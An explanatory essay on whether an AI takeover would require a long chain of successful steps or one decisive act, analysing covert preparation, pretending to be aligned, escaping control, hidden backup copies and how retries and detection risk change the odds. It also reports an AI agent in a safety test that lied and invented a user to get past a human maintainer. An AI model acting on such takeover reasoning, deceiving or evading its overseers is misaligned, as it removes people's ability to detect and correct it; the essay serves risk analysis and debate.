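# Does an AI takeover need a long chain of successes or one decisive act?

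## What do the two sides claim?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent the training of AI models on people's ratings of their answers, gave a similar definition in a public lecture in Toronto in November 2026. Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026) that Christiano meant a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be about as effective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

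People who take the possibility of an AI takeover seriously still disagree about whether an attempt could succeed, which is a separate question from whether an AI would want to make one. Skeptics argue that an AI would have to escape its supervisors' control, obtain money and computing power, gain some hold over factories, armies or governments, avoid detection, and finally overcome any remaining resistance. Any of these steps could fail. If the plan is conjunctive, meaning that it succeeds only if every step succeeds, the steps' probabilities multiply, so a long list can leave the AI with poor odds even when each step would probably work.

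Pessimists have two replies, and a person can accept one without the other. The first is that a planner far better than humans would not rely on a plan in which every step had to succeed. It would prepare alternatives, watch for trouble and change course, so a failed step would only delay it. The second is that the AI could behave well, for years if necessary, until a single act was enough to take over. Pessimists who give the second reply concede something to the skeptic, since an AI would have little reason to wait if it could reliably recover from a bad start in an open fight.

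"Skeptic" and "pessimist" here refer only to opinions on this point. A skeptic about takeover plans may still think AI is very dangerous in other ways, and a pessimist may doubt that any AI will ever want to take over.

### The terms, in a coup plot

Suppose a group of officers wants to overthrow a government. They need to recruit the commander of a regiment near the capital, get fuel and ammunition, learn the president's movements, and occupy the palace and the television station on the chosen night. Each of these is a step, meaning something that has to turn out a certain way for the plan to continue unchanged.

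The officers approach a colonel, who declines but tells nobody, so they try a different colonel. This is a setback, a failed step after which the attempt can continue, by a retry or another route. If the first colonel goes to the president instead, the plotters are in prison by morning. This is a fatal failure, a failed step that ends the attempt for good. The plotters took the same step in both cases and only the colonel's response differed, so a list of steps does not by itself show how dangerous each one is.

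A colonel who agrees to join the plotters is a foothold, a lasting gain they can use in later steps. For an AI, footholds might be money, access, computing power or allies. Enough footholds give the plotters a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which they would succeed in taking over if they tried. They can hold this advantage while the president is still giving orders. The night at the palace is the decisive act, a single action or short burst of action after which the other side can no longer reverse the outcome. An AI could hold a decisive strategic advantage for years without using it, and several AIs could together hold one that none of them held alone.

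Coup plotters capture one country's chain of command, and clerks and soldiers who had no part in the plot keep doing their jobs. The comparison with a coup is limited because an AI would need similar control, or a substitute for it, in every country that could stop it.

### Four questions in one dispute

"A long chain or one decisive act?" combines four questions, and the same person may agree with the skeptic on one and the pessimist on another.

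The number of steps in a takeover depends on how finely one divides the work, since "recruit an ally" might be one step or twenty. It also depends on when one starts counting, since a coup carried out in one night might have taken three years to prepare.

The two sides disagree about how likely each step is to succeed. Pessimists point to the gap in ability between the AI and the people in its way. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton compared human supervision of a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult. Skeptics answer that some steps depend on things the AI does not control, however clever it is, such as how long a factory takes to build or what a stranger decides to do.

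Whether a takeover attempt can survive a failure is a separate question from how many steps it needs. Someone driving across a continent makes hundreds of turns and can get a dozen wrong and still arrive only a few hours late, while an assassin with one bullet fails if that shot misses. *Extinction Attacks*, an essay on the skeptical side, relies mostly on this point. It describes an AI that tries to wipe out humanity but kills only 100 million people, and whose part in the attack is well understood. The survivors would plausibly shut the AI down and search every server in the world for its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The essay grants that uncertainty would be much less of a problem for an AI that could attack again and again without consequence.

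The two sides disagree about whether long preparation would expose the AI. *Extinction Attacks* describes a trade-off in which the more time and effort an AI spends ensuring that its attack will work, the greater the risk that someone notices and thwarts it. A popular version of the waiting argument, IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, argues that time helps the AI. In that scenario the AI accumulates resources, earns trust and makes itself part of infrastructure, security and the economy, until human resistance "would be negligible". Much of this preparation would happen in plain view, with people's approval, so the AI would need to hide only its intention.

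The answers also affect one another. If a plotter recruits three spare colonels, the plan can survive a refusal, but three more people might reveal it. An AI would face the same trade-off if its backups were human accomplices, who could inform on it. Extra copies of itself might not inform on it, though someone could still find them.

### How the dispute arose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set most of the terms in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose title refers to any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, summarized its takeover scenario in *Superintelligence 8* (2014). It has four phases:

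- Pre-criticality: researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself.
- Recursive self-improvement: the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and its intelligence rises explosively.
- Covert preparation: the AI draws up a long-term plan, pretends to be nice, and escapes from human control if it needs to.
- Overt implementation: the AI carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing humans at the outset to remove opposition.

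Bostrom's account already contains both of the pessimist's replies. In the covert phase, the AI "develops a robust plan for achieving its long-term goals", and the open phase begins once the AI is capable enough that it no longer needs to hide. The whole sequence is long, but its hostile and visible part may be short.

Grace also lists the "superpowers" that Bostrom thought most useful to such an AI: amplifying its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. By definition, then, an AI with the strategizing superpower is a better strategist than all its possible opponents together. A skeptic who grants that an AI could have this superpower can hardly argue that it would fail through bad planning.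 The skeptic would do better to question whether any AI would become that capable, or whether such strategic skill would bring power with it.

Grace quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who raised the latter doubt in an early review of the book. Bostrom had argued that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humanity an enormous gain in physical power. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom supposed that a superintelligence would be to humans as a human is to a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were instead like "an elephant to a mouse".

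The idea that an AI could take over in a single decisive act comes mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful enough system would look at least as deadly as a world in which everybody "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". He also argued that a system with even a moderate channel of influence on the world would have little difficulty building overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure. The essay popularized the phrase "first critical try", which refers to his view that humans have to give a dangerous AI safe goals at the first attempt, because a failure would kill everyone and leave nobody to learn from it. The skeptic makes a similar argument but thinks that the AI is the side that gets no second chance.

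Critics of the scenarios that circulated in 2022 objected that pessimists had argued too little for the hostile takeover itself and had given more attention to when powerful AI would arrive. They argued that more thinking might not speed up science very much, because research also depends on data, instruments and new concepts. New weapons, they said, need factories, materials and rounds of testing, and the F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to production at scale. They also argued that an AI that had to win over large numbers of people would lack the personal presence that successful leaders have relied on, that using a human front man would make it dependent on that person, and that governments could freeze its money. The critics did not call these obstacles insurmountable, but they objected that pessimists tended to define their AI as having the necessary skills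 instead of explaining how it would acquire them.

Some pessimists gave an answer that doesn't assume superpowers. They argued that if AIs of roughly human ability became numerous enough, their combined population and resources could come to rival those of human civilization, and they would think and communicate faster than people do. This speed would shorten some delays in research, but not the time an experiment takes to run.

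AI Impacts, a research group, raised a different problem with Yudkowsky's image of everyone falling over dead. If that happened in something like the current society, the AI would likely doom itself too, so defeating humans would not be enough for it to win. *AGI Ruin* avoids this outcome by having the AI first make itself independent of human infrastructure, which adds a large task before the decisive act.

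A further objection, from the blogger titotal (2024) in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, is that theorists almost always focus on a near-flawless superintelligence and treat its mediocre or buggy predecessors as unimportant. The title refers to a video-game player famous for charging into battle before the team was ready. A faulty AI that attacked too early would fail, and the failure could frighten governments into cooperating before a more capable system could attack. titotal describes this argument as speculation about technology that does not exist.

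### Who holds each view now

Yudkowsky has not softened his position. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, maintains that "superintelligences don't give warning shots" and that an AI capable of killing everyone is not the sort to make clumsy mistakes that give people a chance to shut it down. The page accepts that a much weaker AI could cause a disaster, as titotal envisages, but is less hopeful than titotal that it would help. It argues that people have mostly shrugged off AIs that lied or tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that a disaster caused by a weak AI might persuade companies that they need a smarter one.

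Christiano's warning carries a different kind of weight because he has long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). In the first Toronto lecture, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, and put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%, and that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence in that time if developers do not slow down (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) reports that Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was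 speaking as a private citizen.

None of these figures is an estimate of how often an attempted takeover would succeed. The takeover figures also include the chance that a powerful enough AI exists by then and the chance that it tries, while the one-in-three figure concerns only whether superintelligence exists. Christiano's comments about the defenders bear more directly on the dispute. In Patel's interview, Christiano doubts that the AI companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong, which is an opinion about whether preparation can stay hidden. In Toronto, Christiano also described a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which an AI agent posted malicious code to an online software project. Field reports that when a human maintainer stood in its way, the agent lied and invented a user to argue its case. One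 agent's persistence on one task is far from a plan to take over the world, but the agent treated the obstacle as a setback, and the pessimist's first reply depends on that kind of behavior.

Hinton shares the alarm and, according to Semafor, regards one chance in ten that humanity dies out as "not unreasonable".

Some skeptics also have doubts that don't depend on the number of steps. Some expect many AIs of similar strength, none able to overpower all the others, and think an AI would usually gain more from trade and law than from war. Others accept that an AI could do terrible damage but deny that it could take over.

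The two camps also disagree about who has to produce the detailed story. Skeptics want pessimists to spell out the steps so that others can check them. *Takeover Not Required*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, answers that people can almost always construct a plausible-sounding story in which things go well, and that they should "play the video forward" from the present without assuming convenient miracles on humanity's behalf. A skeptic can reply that people can almost always construct a plausible-sounding story in which the AI wins, too.

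Shared definitions would remove some of this disagreement but probably not most of it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of human-level AI for the research organization RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and found that differing definitions account for only part of the spread. People with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

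## When does a long plan have a small chance of success?

The skeptic starts by multiplying probabilities. Suppose a plan has n steps that must all succeed, each with probability p, and the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds of another. The plan then succeeds with probability p^n. Ten steps at 0.5 each give about 0.001. Ten steps at 0.9 give about 0.35, and a hundred steps at 0.9 give about one chance in 38,000. For an even chance overall, each step would need a probability of about 0.93 in a ten-step plan, or 0.993 in a hundred-step plan.

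Nobody disputes this arithmetic, but it assumes that the AI needs every step on the list, that the steps are independent, and that a single failure ends the attempt. Pessimists doubt all three assumptions.

### The premises of a forecast and the steps of a plan

Writers on AI risk also multiply probabilities for a different purpose, which is to estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe at all. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out six premises about the world up to 2070. Carlsmith gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

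1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
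5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. The result is an existential catastrophe, which means roughly that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith asked readers to put very little weight on the numbers, since low and high guesses in the same calculation gave results from about 1% to 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

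An AI attempting a takeover would not have to make these premises come true one after another. The first three concern engineers, customers and the difficulty of a technical problem, and will be settled before any attempt begins. Only the fifth concerns whether AIs that seek power would end up with all of it, and Carlsmith put that at 40%, eight times his overall estimate of 5%. The 5% is therefore not evidence that takeover plans are fragile. The 40% is a single judgment about many AI systems acting at once and how people would respond after a disaster, rather than a product of the odds of separate steps. Carlsmith hesitated to go higher because $1 trillion of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of disempowering everyone.

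Critics still contest the other premises. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with a wide range of goals would have reason to seek power. Thorstad finds that none of the leading defenses establishes a strong enough version. If that is right, a takeover attempt is less likely, but an attempt would be just as likely to succeed.

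### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass, from an early "free-for-all" through Iowa and New Hampshire to a possible fight at the party convention, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them, according to *multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki article on the episode. At 50% each, the two remaining stages would have left him a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

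Yudkowsky used Silver's forecast to illustrate a mistake he named the multiple stage fallacy, in which someone splits an event into stages, gives each a probability, multiplies them, and gets a misleadingly small number. He described three ways this happens.

One mistake in estimating a long plan's chance of success is to use the wrong probabilities. The probability for the fifth stage should be the chance of passing it given that the first four have gone well, and a world where they have may be very different from the one the forecaster expects. Yudkowsky thought Silver was picturing Trump as he was in 2015 collecting delegates the following spring, but a Trump who had got that far would have shown himself to be a much stronger candidate. Even people who know the rule find it hard to follow, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through it.

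People also overlook alternatives. A plan does not need everything on the list if there are several ways to reach a stage, or if the goal can be reached without it. For example, Trump won enough delegates that the convention fight, Silver's sixth stage, never took place.

Yudkowsky also complained that people are reluctant to give high probabilities. Someone who has read about overconfidence may feel uneasy about giving anything 95%. A forecaster who never goes above 80% can make any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, and a motivated skeptic will be tempted to do so.

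Lists of takeover steps are open to the same mistakes. If an AI has already escaped its developers' control and raised money unnoticed, it is probably either very capable or facing poor defenses, so its next step is more likely to succeed than it seemed at the start. The AI may also have several ways to raise money. And a reader who gives each of ten steps an 80% chance of success has given the AI an overall chance of about 11%, perhaps without meaning to.

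Yudkowsky's other example was an estimate by Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and blogger, of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that all his probabilities were conditional on the earlier stages going well, as a footnote had explained. He said he had considered other routes and found none likely enough to matter. He also said he had wanted cryonics to work, and had decided in advance what result would persuade him to sign up. Kaufman accepted that it is hard to imagine oneself in a surprising world, and thought this was a reason to take such estimates less seriously.

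Kaufman also defended the method in general, arguing that splitting a project into steps guards against the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their own plans to go more smoothly than they do. Businesses routinely estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something by multiplying together the shares who get through each stage, and he judged that this works much better than guessing the total. He added that two bad examples, one of them disputed, could not show that the method usually fails.

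Kaufman is right about the mathematics. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds whether or not the events are independent. If the answer is wrong, either a factor was wrong or the outcome did not need all three events. Yudkowsky's warning is best taken as advice about choosing the factors, although he recommended that nobody reason this way at all.

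The AI forecasts show how hard it is to follow that advice. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares pointed out that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will drift towards 1 in 2^n. This is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares's own guesses for a three-premise version of the argument came to 77%. When he went through all six premises, quickly and without adjusting for the first answer, he got 69%. He took the difference as a sign that he too had not fully corrected for the problem.

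Carlsmith had anticipated some of this in an appendix to the report, which contains the three-premise version. It also came out at about 5%, though he admitted he was used to thinking in terms of six. In reply to Soares, he argued that some claims really are conjunctive. For example, it is right to multiply the probabilities when someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. A forecaster needs to divide a claim where it naturally divides and make any common cause a separate premise. If Trump's chances depended mainly on whether he was an effective campaigner, a forecaster should have estimated that directly.

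A more recent exchange went over the same ground. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, listed five ways in which humanity might escape disaster:

- nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%)
- ordinary training makes them safe (70%)
- more sophisticated safety methods succeed (70%)
- a near miss leads people to shut the AI down (60%)
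- the AI turns out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone (20%)

Each figure assumes that the earlier escapes have failed, and the chance that all five fail is 2.6%. Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered that calling a probability conditional does not make it so. The blogger had appealed to general uncertainty about each step, but Harms thinks someone imagining one particular world in detail cannot appeal to general uncertainty at every new step.

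Only the last two items concern what happens once an AI acts against people. Together they leave the AI a 32% chance of success (0.4 × 0.8), close to Carlsmith's 40% for the comparable premise. The self-described "rosy optimist" is therefore not very skeptical that a takeover plan could work. Most of the optimism comes from expecting that the AI would never want to carry one out.

### The same mistake in reverse

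An outcome is disjunctive if any one of several events would bring it about. Small errors in estimating the chance of each event push the overall probability up. If an AI had ten independent routes to power, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 65%. A pessimist who only says that there are many routes is relying on the same calculation without giving the numbers. But if all ten routes depend on fooling the same monitoring system, they could succeed or fail together, and the true chance of at least one success might be little more than 10%.

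Soares argued in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that survival is the long plan, in which every part must succeed. Humanity needs a workable strategy for using powerful AI safely, a leading organization that adopts it, enough time, a solution to the technical problem of giving AI safe goals, and an organization able to tell a real solution from a fake one. Soares acknowledged that this might be the multiple stage fallacy in reverse, and that the items are correlated, since a civilization competent enough to solve one of these problems would be more likely to solve the rest. Adding items to the list therefore cannot push the chance of survival below the chance that Soares is wrong about how competent people will be. He still put the chance of ruin above 90% because he thought he was unlikely to be wrong about that.

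In a comment on the essay, titotal objected that Soares had left out the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Every item on Soares's list concerns what people must do to build and use AI safely, so Soares assumes that an AI that slips through will win. Skeptics and pessimists about takeover plans disagree on that assumption.

Harms gave a simpler case of the reversed error. To survive superintelligence for the next hundred years, humanity must survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. Someone who knows nothing about 2093 might put the chance of surviving that year at 99%, to avoid sounding too sure. But multiplying a hundred such estimates together gives a 63% chance of extinction over the century, which results only from repeating that caution for every year.

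In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne offer a more careful version. They describe four layers of protection: AI never becomes powerful enough, humanity bans further development, the AI's goals keep it from destroying people, or people detect and disable dangerous systems. Disaster requires all four to fail. They estimate each layer's chance of holding if the earlier ones have failed, and they note that the result depends on whether the layers share the same weaknesses. If each layer had an even chance of holding, the probability of disaster would be 1 in 16, about 6%. To bring it below 1%, each layer would need more than a 68% chance of holding. Although multiplying the chances of failure makes disaster look less likely, they conclude that an optimist would need to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk.

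Whichever side chooses the list can therefore influence the answer. Soares suggested writing one account in which catastrophe requires several things to all happen and another in which survival does, then trying to reconcile the two.

### What changes if the AI can retry

These corrections still treat each step as something that happens or doesn't, which leaves no room for setbacks.

Suppose that on each try at a step the AI succeeds with probability s and fails fatally with probability f. Otherwise it suffers a setback and can try again with the same odds. Let q be the chance that it eventually passes the step. It may pass at once, with probability s. Or it may have a setback, with probability 1 − s − f, which returns it to where it started, with the same chance q of passing in the end. So

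q = s + (1 − s − f) × q

and solving for q gives

q = s / (s + f)

The probability of a setback has dropped out because setbacks cause delay but don't affect which of the two final results comes first. The dice game craps works the same way. A player whose first roll is a 4 keeps rolling until a 4 or a 7 comes up. There are three ways to roll a 4 and six ways to roll a 7, so the player wins one time in three, however many other numbers appear in between.

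A plan with n independent steps of this kind succeeds with probability (s/(s + f))^n. The table shows some results for an AI that succeeds half the time on each try.

| Chance of fatal failure per try (f) | Chance of eventually passing one step | Ten steps | A hundred steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.16 | about 1 in 80 million |
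| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 | less than 1 in 10^30 |

In the bottom row, every failure is fatal, and a ten-step plan has the skeptic's original 0.001 chance of success. In the row where one try in a hundred is fatal, the AI fails about as often on each try, but the ten-step plan succeeds about four times in five. A skeptic and a pessimist could therefore agree on the list of steps and the chance of success at each try, yet their estimates of the plan's chance of success could differ by a factor of 800.

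For the whole plan to have at least an even chance of success, the ratio of fatal failures to successes, f/s, must be no more than 2^(1/n) − 1, where n is the number of steps. For ten steps the limit is about 7%, or roughly one fatal failure for every fourteen successes. For a hundred steps it is 0.7%, or one for every 144. If an AI had a 2% risk of being caught and shut down on each try, and usually succeeded on the first or second try, it would have at least an even chance of completing ten steps but very poor odds of completing a hundred.

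A long plan can still be likely to succeed when most tries at each step fail, as long as the AI can try again and few failures are fatal. Suppose one AI succeeds on one try in twenty and fails fatally on one in two thousand, while another succeeds on half its tries and fails fatally on one in two hundred. Each is 100 times as likely to succeed on a given try as to fail fatally, so each would complete a ten-step plan about 90% of the time. The first would need about 200 tries and the second about 20, which matters if tries are slow or someone is keeping track of them.

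### Where the retry model is too simple

The formula assumes fixed odds, independent steps and unlimited time. Relaxing these assumptions greatly changes the numbers, sometimes up and sometimes down.

Correlation between steps usually makes a long plan more likely to succeed. Suppose the defenders are equally likely to be lax throughout, so that f is 0.01, or alert throughout, so that f is 0.5, while s is 0.5 in both cases. The AI's chance of passing a step is 0.98 against lax defenders and 0.5 against alert ones, which averages 0.74. If the steps were independent, a ten-step plan would have about a 5% chance of success. The actual chance is 41%, because the AI has about an 82% chance of completing the plan against lax defenders and almost no chance against alert ones. An AI that has passed nine steps is almost certainly facing lax defenders, so its chance of passing the tenth is about 0.98.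 This illustrates Yudkowsky's point about conditional probabilities. The example also partly supports the skeptic's view, because the plan still has a 59% chance of failure, which depends mostly on whether the defenders are alert, and people can influence that.

Success at one step can also make the next less likely to succeed. A theft that raises money may start an investigation, in which case multiplying the separate odds of each step would overstate the plan's chance of success. Gaining a foothold may instead improve the odds of every later step.

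Part of the skeptic's argument holds again when the AI faces a deadline. With s at 0.5 and f at 0.01, ten steps have a 0.82 chance of success given unlimited time. If the AI has only thirty tries for the whole plan, the chance is still 0.81. With twenty tries it falls to 0.51, and with fifteen to 0.14. With ten, which leaves no room for a setback, it returns to 0.001. An AI might face a deadline because its developers are about to replace it, because a rival system is catching up, or because the defenders' tools improve each month. An AI that is free to choose when to begin has more room for setbacks than one that must act before a fixed date.

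Retries can also raise suspicion, whereas the derivation assumes that a setback returns the AI to exactly where it started. Suppose the risk of fatal failure starts at 0.01 and doubles with every setback, up to a ceiling of 0.5. If suspicion fades after each completed step, so that the risk drops back to 0.01, the ten-step plan succeeds with probability 0.59. If suspicion carries over from one step to the next, the probability is 0.12. The first try is no riskier here than in the version that gave 0.82, so almost all of the difference comes from whether the defenders remember and share what they have seen. A skeptic who wants to show that long plans fail would therefore do well to argue that separate institutions would link separate incidents.

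Backup routes only help while the AI can still use them. Suppose each route through a step has a 0.5 chance of success and a 0.1 chance of ending the attempt. An AI with one route passes the step 50% of the time. With three routes tried in turn, it passes 78% of the time, and more routes can raise this to at most 83%, which is s/(s + f) again. Over ten steps, its chance of success is about 0.08 with three routes per step and 0.16 with unlimited routes. A fatal failure leaves the AI in what planning theorists call a dead end, a state from which it can no longer reach the goal. For example, if its developers shut it down, it can't try another way of raising money.

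A backup helps more when it lets the plan survive a failure. If a copy of the AI were running somewhere its developers did not know about, the discovery of the original could set the plan back instead of ending it, which would lower f directly. This depends on the copy escaping whatever caught the original. If people searched every server after a failed attack, a hundred copies might be little safer than one.

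In the model, the number of steps alone is also a poor guide to a plan's chance of success. When f is small compared with s, that chance depends almost entirely on n × f/s, the number of steps multiplied by the ratio of fatal failures to successes. A hundred steps at a ratio of 0.2% and ten steps at 2% both appear in the table as 0.82. If somebody rewrites a ten-step plan as a hundred smaller steps, the AI still does the same things and runs the same risks, so each small step must carry about a tenth of the danger of an original step. A skeptic who lengthens the list but keeps the old odds for every step makes the plan look less likely to succeed without identifying a new risk.

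Adding steps to a plan still lowers its chance of success if each one brings its own chance of getting caught. But even a plan with ten thousand steps eventually succeeds if no failure is fatal, while a five-step plan with even odds at each step fails 97% of the time if every failure is fatal. The ratio of fatal failures to successes therefore matters more than the number of steps. For an AI trying to take over, that ratio depends on how often a failed step would reveal the attempt and whether people could then stop it.

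## What does planning theory say about surviving setbacks?

The retry model in the previous section treats the risk of a fatal failure as fixed, but a planner can often change that risk by taking a different route or preparing in advance. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI, write programs that choose actions to reach a goal. Some of them study actions that can go wrong, and have measured how well a program does if it only recovers from problems after they happen, and how much better it does if it also looks ahead.

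### Four ways to plan a drive

*The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) describes a test problem called Tireworld. A car has to cross a map of towns, and on each stretch of road it has a 15% chance of a flat tire. Some towns have a spare, and the car can carry one at a time. If it gets a flat when no spare is available, it can never reach its destination.

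The simplest plan is a fixed sequence of actions, such as a list of nine roads to take in order. A flat tire makes this plan fail even if there is a spare in the trunk, because the list doesn't include changing it.

A contingent plan states in advance what to do for each outcome that might be observed. For example, the driver might plan to fit the spare if a tire goes flat, and then detour through a town that has another spare. *Planning for Contingencies*, by Pryor and Collins, describes Cassandra, a program that writes such plans, including steps for finding out which branch to follow. These plans can become very large. If each of nine stretches of road may or may not cause a flat, there are 512 possible combinations.

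A policy gives an action for every state. In Tireworld, a state consists of the car's location, whether it has a flat, whether it is carrying a spare, and which towns still have spares. The driver looks up the current state and does what the policy prescribes, without having to remember how the car got there. But each additional true-or-false fact doubles the number of states, so a complete policy for a complicated problem may be too big to compute.

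Replanning means making a new plan from the current situation whenever something unexpected happens. A driver who replans picks a route and thinks about flat tires only after getting one. This saves a lot of work because the driver never plans for problems that don't occur. But it also gives the driver no reason to pick up a spare beforehand, and once a tire is flat it may be too late to get one.

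### The success of a simple replanner

The best-known replanning program is FF-Replan, which Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe as having obvious shortcomings. It works as follows:

1. It rewrites the problem as if every action had a predictable result. In the original version, each action always has its most likely result, so driving never causes a flat.
2. It gives the simplified problem to FF, a fast planner for predictable worlds, which finds a sequence of actions leading from the current state to the goal.
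3. It takes the next action and observes what happens.
4. If the result is the expected one, it continues with the plan. Otherwise it goes back to step 2 and plans from the new state.

FF-Replan won the first international competition for planning under uncertainty, held in 2004, without using probabilities. Most of the other planners explicitly accounted for them. Seven research groups submitted ten planners, and each planner had up to fifteen minutes to attempt a problem thirty times.

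According to Younes and colleagues, who organized the competition, FF-Replan won mainly because many of the problems were familiar puzzles with some noise added. Fourteen of the twenty problems involved either stacking blocks, which slipped onto the table a quarter of the time, or delivering boxes by trucks and planes, with a one-in-five chance that a truck would end up in the wrong city. These mishaps caused delays but never made the goal unreachable. On the other six problems, FF-Replan did worse than most of its rivals.

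The competition included two versions of Tireworld. In one, the driver could phone for expensive roadside help, and FF-Replan reached the destination in all thirty attempts. In the other, the driver had no phone, and FF-Replan arrived only seven times. A flat was equally likely in both versions, but without a phone it could leave the driver stranded. Unlike FF-Replan, a planner called mGPT took probabilities into account, and it arrived sixteen times in the version without a phone.

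FF-Replan was not an official entry in the next competition, in 2006, which Givan helped to run, but Yoon and colleagues tested a newer version on the same problems. This version treats each possible result of an action as a separate action, as if the driver could choose to drive without getting a flat. Although this is even more optimistic, it keeps the planner from overlooking useful but unlikely results. In one problem from 2004, each attempt to board a plane worked only one time in twenty and otherwise changed nothing. The original version assumed that boarding never worked, so it failed the problem every time, while the newer one kept trying to board and always reached the goal.

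*Results of Probabilistic Track in the 5th International Planning Competition* (Bonet and Givan, 2006) reports that the official winner, FPG, succeeded in 54% of its attempts. FF-Replan averaged about 77% across the nine types of problem. It beat FPG on eight of them and ranked first or second among all the planners on every one.

Five of the nine problem types contained dead ends, and FF-Replan came first on three of those. Yoon and colleagues suggest that FF-Replan could handle larger problems than its rivals, and they also found that some problems were easier than they looked. In many of the 2006 Tireworld problems, the driver did not need to choose a route carefully, and in others, by luck, no tire went flat during FF-Replan's attempts. So the presence of dead ends does not by itself explain when replanning fails.

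### When looking ahead makes a difference

Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, offered a more precise explanation. They called a problem "probabilistically interesting" if a planner that treats the world as predictable would lose information it needs to do well. A blog post, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, gives their conditions in plain language:

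- There is more than one path from the start to the goal.
- The planner can influence which path it follows, instead of leaving it entirely to luck.
- Somewhere on the way, the planner can choose between actions with different chances of leading to a dead end, and it could still reach the goal after either one.

The last condition excludes dead ends that are easy to avoid. If an action can never lead to the goal, even FF-Replan will leave it out of its plan. It also excludes problems in which every choice carries the same risk, since a planner that looks ahead then has no safer route to choose.

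Little and Thiébaux illustrated this with a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, someone nearby will certainly put the ladder back. The person could instead come down without it, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall.

The original FF-Replan climbs down because that is the shorter plan and its most likely result is a safe arrival. The newer version also climbs down, because it plans as if it could choose the result in which nobody falls. Both versions therefore run a 40% risk of a fall, after which no replanning can help.

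A third simplification does work here. It gives each action a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability of the result that the plan relies on. The climb then has a penalty of −ln(0.6), about 0.51, while calling for help has a penalty of zero because it is certain to work. But this method fails on other problems because it doesn't account for what happens after a setback. Suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time and is otherwise fatal, while another succeeds half the time and can be repeated safely. The method selects the first, with a penalty of 0.11 against 0.69, although someone who kept trying the second would eventually succeed.

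Later programs dealt with this by considering many possible futures. *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for Online Probabilistic Planning* (Yoon, Ruml and colleagues, 2010) describes a planner that generates a large sample of futures, fixing the outcome of every chance event in each one. It makes a plan for each future, then compares the available actions by their average results. The climber falls in about 40% of these futures, so climbing scores about 0.6 and calling for help scores 1. This planner solved problems that researchers had designed to defeat FF-Replan, although it needed far more computation.

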